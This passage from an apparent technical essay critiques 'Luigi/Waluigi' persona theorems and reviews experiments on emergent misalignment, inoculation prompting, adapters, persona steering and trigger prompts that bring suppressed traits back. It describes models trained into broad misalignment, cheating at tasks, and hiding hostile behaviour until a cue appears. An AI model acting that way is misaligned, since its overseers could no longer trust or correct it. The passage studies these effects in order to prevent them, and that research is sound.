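Two exactly opposite personas can never both gain from pooling. Waluigi's distribution is Luigi's raised to the power −1 and rescaled. Luigi gains only if the expected value of Luigi's log-probability is higher under the pool than under Luigi's own distribution. Waluigi gains only if this expected value is lower under the pool than under Waluigi's distribution. As the discussion of sharpening showed, the expected value rises with the power, so it is lower under Waluigi's distribution than under Luigi's,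 and no pool can meet both conditions. Personas that are opposed only in the weaker sense of having a negative inner product can both gain in some groups.

### Bringing out the bad persona in order to suppress it

In the other persona theorem, Lee and colleagues claim that bringing out the Waluigi persona and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than reinforcing Luigi does, for the same limit on how much the model may change.

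Let A be the set of bad outcomes, and let g_A(x) be 1 − P(A) for outcomes in A and −P(A) for all others. To first order, a small change ΔL alters the probability of A by ⟨ΔL, g_A⟩. Lee and colleagues assume that the available changes are the sums of multiples of the existing profiles. These form a flat space S_0, such as a line or a plane. The best reduction with a change of length ε is then

ε × (length of the projection of g_A onto S_0)

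Bringing out a new persona with profile w enlarges the space. Let u be the part of w that no combination of the existing profiles can reproduce. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of the projection rises by ⟨g_A, u⟩²/‖u‖². The achievable reduction is therefore strictly larger if u is nonzero and correlated with g_A. A corollary in the appendix includes these two conditions, but the theorem in the main text omits them.

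In the example, the existing profiles all lie on one line, because Waluigi's is the negative of Luigi's and the neutral one is zero. With ε = 0.1, the best first-order change lowers the probability of a hostile reply from 0.143 to 0.115. Adding a persona whose profile is off that line would allow a reduction to 0.108.

The improvement comes entirely from having more directions to choose from, and a bad persona is no better at providing them than a good one. The available changes include negative multiples, so a good persona with the profile −w would enlarge the space in the same way. In the example, a persona that merely prefers evasive replies would be enough. A perfect opposite of Luigi adds no new directions, because its profile is already on Luigi's line.

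The comparison also leaves out how much the first step changes the model. Both strategies start from the same output P and have the same limit ε, which applies only to the suppression. Lee and colleagues suggest bringing out Waluigi by, for example, training the model to produce the bad outcomes. This would move the model away from P before the suppression began.

The weights also limit what removing a persona can achieve. Suppose a new persona enters the pool with a weight of 0.05 and the other weights shrink in proportion. Removing it and rescaling the others restores the original pool, with the same probability of bad outcomes. Reducing that probability would require giving the persona a negative weight, which the log pools of Lee and colleagues don't allow. The look-ahead method in the previous section does use a negative exponent, so a network can perform this operation, but it is no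 longer pooling in their sense.

Lee and colleagues present the persona theorems, like the rest of their theory, as a baseline rather than a finding about any particular network. They add that the analysis relies on a first-order approximation and that "persona", "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are heuristic names for parts of the probability model.

### Experiments that bring out a bad trait during training

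Several research groups have independently tried what sounds like the second theorem's strategy. Their work mostly concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried to prevent such side effects by training with a short instruction that asks for the unwanted trait and testing without it. In one case, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. In another case, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without the instruction, the model learned to use Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish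 examples included the instruction, it learned to answer in French.

The same method worked on emergent misalignment. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment after training on insecure code, on cheating at tasks and on odd aesthetic preferences, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. For insecure code, a similarly worded instruction that didn't mention the bad behaviour had no such effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole.

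A log-linear model shows how this could work, although the calculation isn't theirs. Suppose 40% of the replies in the training data are hostile (odds of 2 to 3), and the instruction multiplies the model's odds of hostility by 4. With the instruction present, the model matches the data if its odds without the instruction are 1 to 6. About 14% of its replies in ordinary use are then hostile, compared with 40% if it had been trained without the instruction. Training with the instruction in effect subtracts the trait's contribution, which is the negative weight that the theorem requires.

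The calculation assumes that the instruction's effect stays fixed during training. One way to ensure this is to put the trait in a separate component. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first trained an adapter (a small set of additional weights) to produce the unwanted trait. They froze this adapter while a second one learned the task, then discarded the first. In one of their nine setups, the training data contained harmful recommendations about extreme sports, translated into French. They wanted a model that spoke French without becoming misaligned, and tested it by collecting ten answers to each of 48 questions.

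They compared the adapters with four other methods. One was preventative steering, which adds a persona vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, defines a persona vector as the difference between a model's average internal activations in two groups of responses, such as those with and without a character trait. Averaged over the nine setups, the adapters gave the best available trade-offs between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one, but the confidence intervals were too wide to show how much better they were. Of the other four methods, a KL penalty did worst on average, even with the best of three penalty strengths in each setup.

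Three of the setups used traits that a prompt couldn't bring out: writing in an unfamiliar cipher, hate speech the model had learned to refuse, and flattery in a model without instruction training. Inoculation prompting was among the worst methods here, while the adapters did well in all three. This fits the idea that one has to bring out a trait before one can subtract it.

These results resemble the theorem's recommendation, but they don't test it. The researchers wanted to stop the model from acquiring an unwanted trait from its training data, whereas the theorem is about lowering the rate of bad outcomes below what the model already has. The theorem also compares two strategies that move the model equally far in KL divergence, one of which only reinforces a good persona. None of these experiments made that comparison. The unwanted traits also included speaking Spanish, which has no obvious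 opposed persona.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) uses a sequence closer to the theorem's. It examines models' awareness of their own behaviour after training that first misaligned and then realigned them. The models' average score rose from 0.043 to 0.525 after the misaligning step and fell to 0.187 after realignment. If such scores track behaviour, bringing out the bad persona and then training against it left the models worse than before. This doesn't refute the theorem, since the realignment may have been too short, but it shows why the harm done by the first step matters.

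### Traits that return under the right prompt

Prompts can often bring back suppressed traits. Tan and colleagues found that their inoculated models behaved well in ordinary tests, but a system prompt describing the kind of code the model writes could still bring back broad misalignment. Riché and colleagues found that a prompt could do this if it shared keywords with the inoculation prompt, imitated its structure or even negated it. Their simplest adapter left fewer and weaker triggers of this kind.

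Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, found that a prompt was more likely to bring the behaviour back if it put the model into internal states like those the inoculation prompt had produced. Similarity in wording only partly predicted which prompts would act as triggers. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes narrowing the range of triggers by leaving some examples of good behaviour under ordinary prompts, so that the model also learns how to act when it isn't asked for the bad trait.

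The last row of the earlier table also describes a model that looks harmless until a cue turns it hostile, but the cause is different. In the theorem, Waluigi gains weight because training strengthens Luigi while the output has to stay the same. Here, the training data contained the bad behaviour, and the model learned to link it to a cue. A simpler account, with one distribution for each kind of prompt, explains this without any compensation between personas.

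Preventative steering may have side effects of its own. According to *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), the researchers who favoured the method because it preserved a model's abilities didn't check whether the model would still refuse harmful requests. The paper sets out to test this on three models, using vectors for flattery and for making things up.

### Whether training a persona strengthens its opposite

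The most relevant evidence on the first theorem comes from Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They used three pairs of opposite beliefs about oneself: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. For each belief, they trained ten models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by someone with that belief. They then gave the models 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief.

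Training made models choose the trained belief more often, even in kinds of situation the training had not covered, such as explaining why something happened. The belief's share rose by 14 to 24 percentage points, from 16.7%. The training also affected unrelated tasks. Models trained to react as if they were incapable answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief, on factual questions they had previously answered correctly.

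The opposite belief also became more prominent relative to some others. Training on "incapable", for example, raised "capable" relative to "worthy" and "lovable". This pattern appeared in all ten models, and in Wu and colleagues' statistical model it was a little under half as large as the effect on the trained belief. The effect resembles Nardo's suggestion that specifying a trait makes its opposite easier to elicit, since training on a belief about competence seems to make competence in general more salient.

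The rise was only relative. By the reported figures, replies of the opposite valence fell as a group from half of all choices to between a fifth and a third. The theorem's main condition is that the output hardly changes, and the models' output changed a great deal. The positive beliefs also did not bring out a generally bad character. On free-form questions that test for emergent misalignment, at most 0.1% of the answers from any of the belief-trained models were misaligned, compared with 8.9% to 17.4% for models trained on data known to cause it. This counts against a Waluigi effect in ordinary use, but not against one that appears only when a user tries to bring out the opposite.

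Another difficulty for the theorem is that the first-order formula assumes traits combine by addition, and they may not. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that persona vectors can weaken each other when both traits are easy to steer, while traits that a model shows without steering act as anchors. It recommends thinking of traits as places on a map rather than as independent sliders. The formula might still hold for changes smaller than those made by steering.

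If training did make an opposite persona easier to bring out, the cause could be compensation between weights, or the model could have become more responsive to personas of every kind. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compares models before and after training and finds that the average strength of persona effects changed by a factor of between 0.76 and 4.96. In the OLMo-3 model, fine-tuning on example answers strengthened 157 of 171 combinations of persona attribute and task, but the effects of gender weakened in all three tasks. A test of the theorem would therefore have to show that a helpful persona's opposite became easier to bring out than unrelated personas did, in a model whose ordinary output had barely changed.
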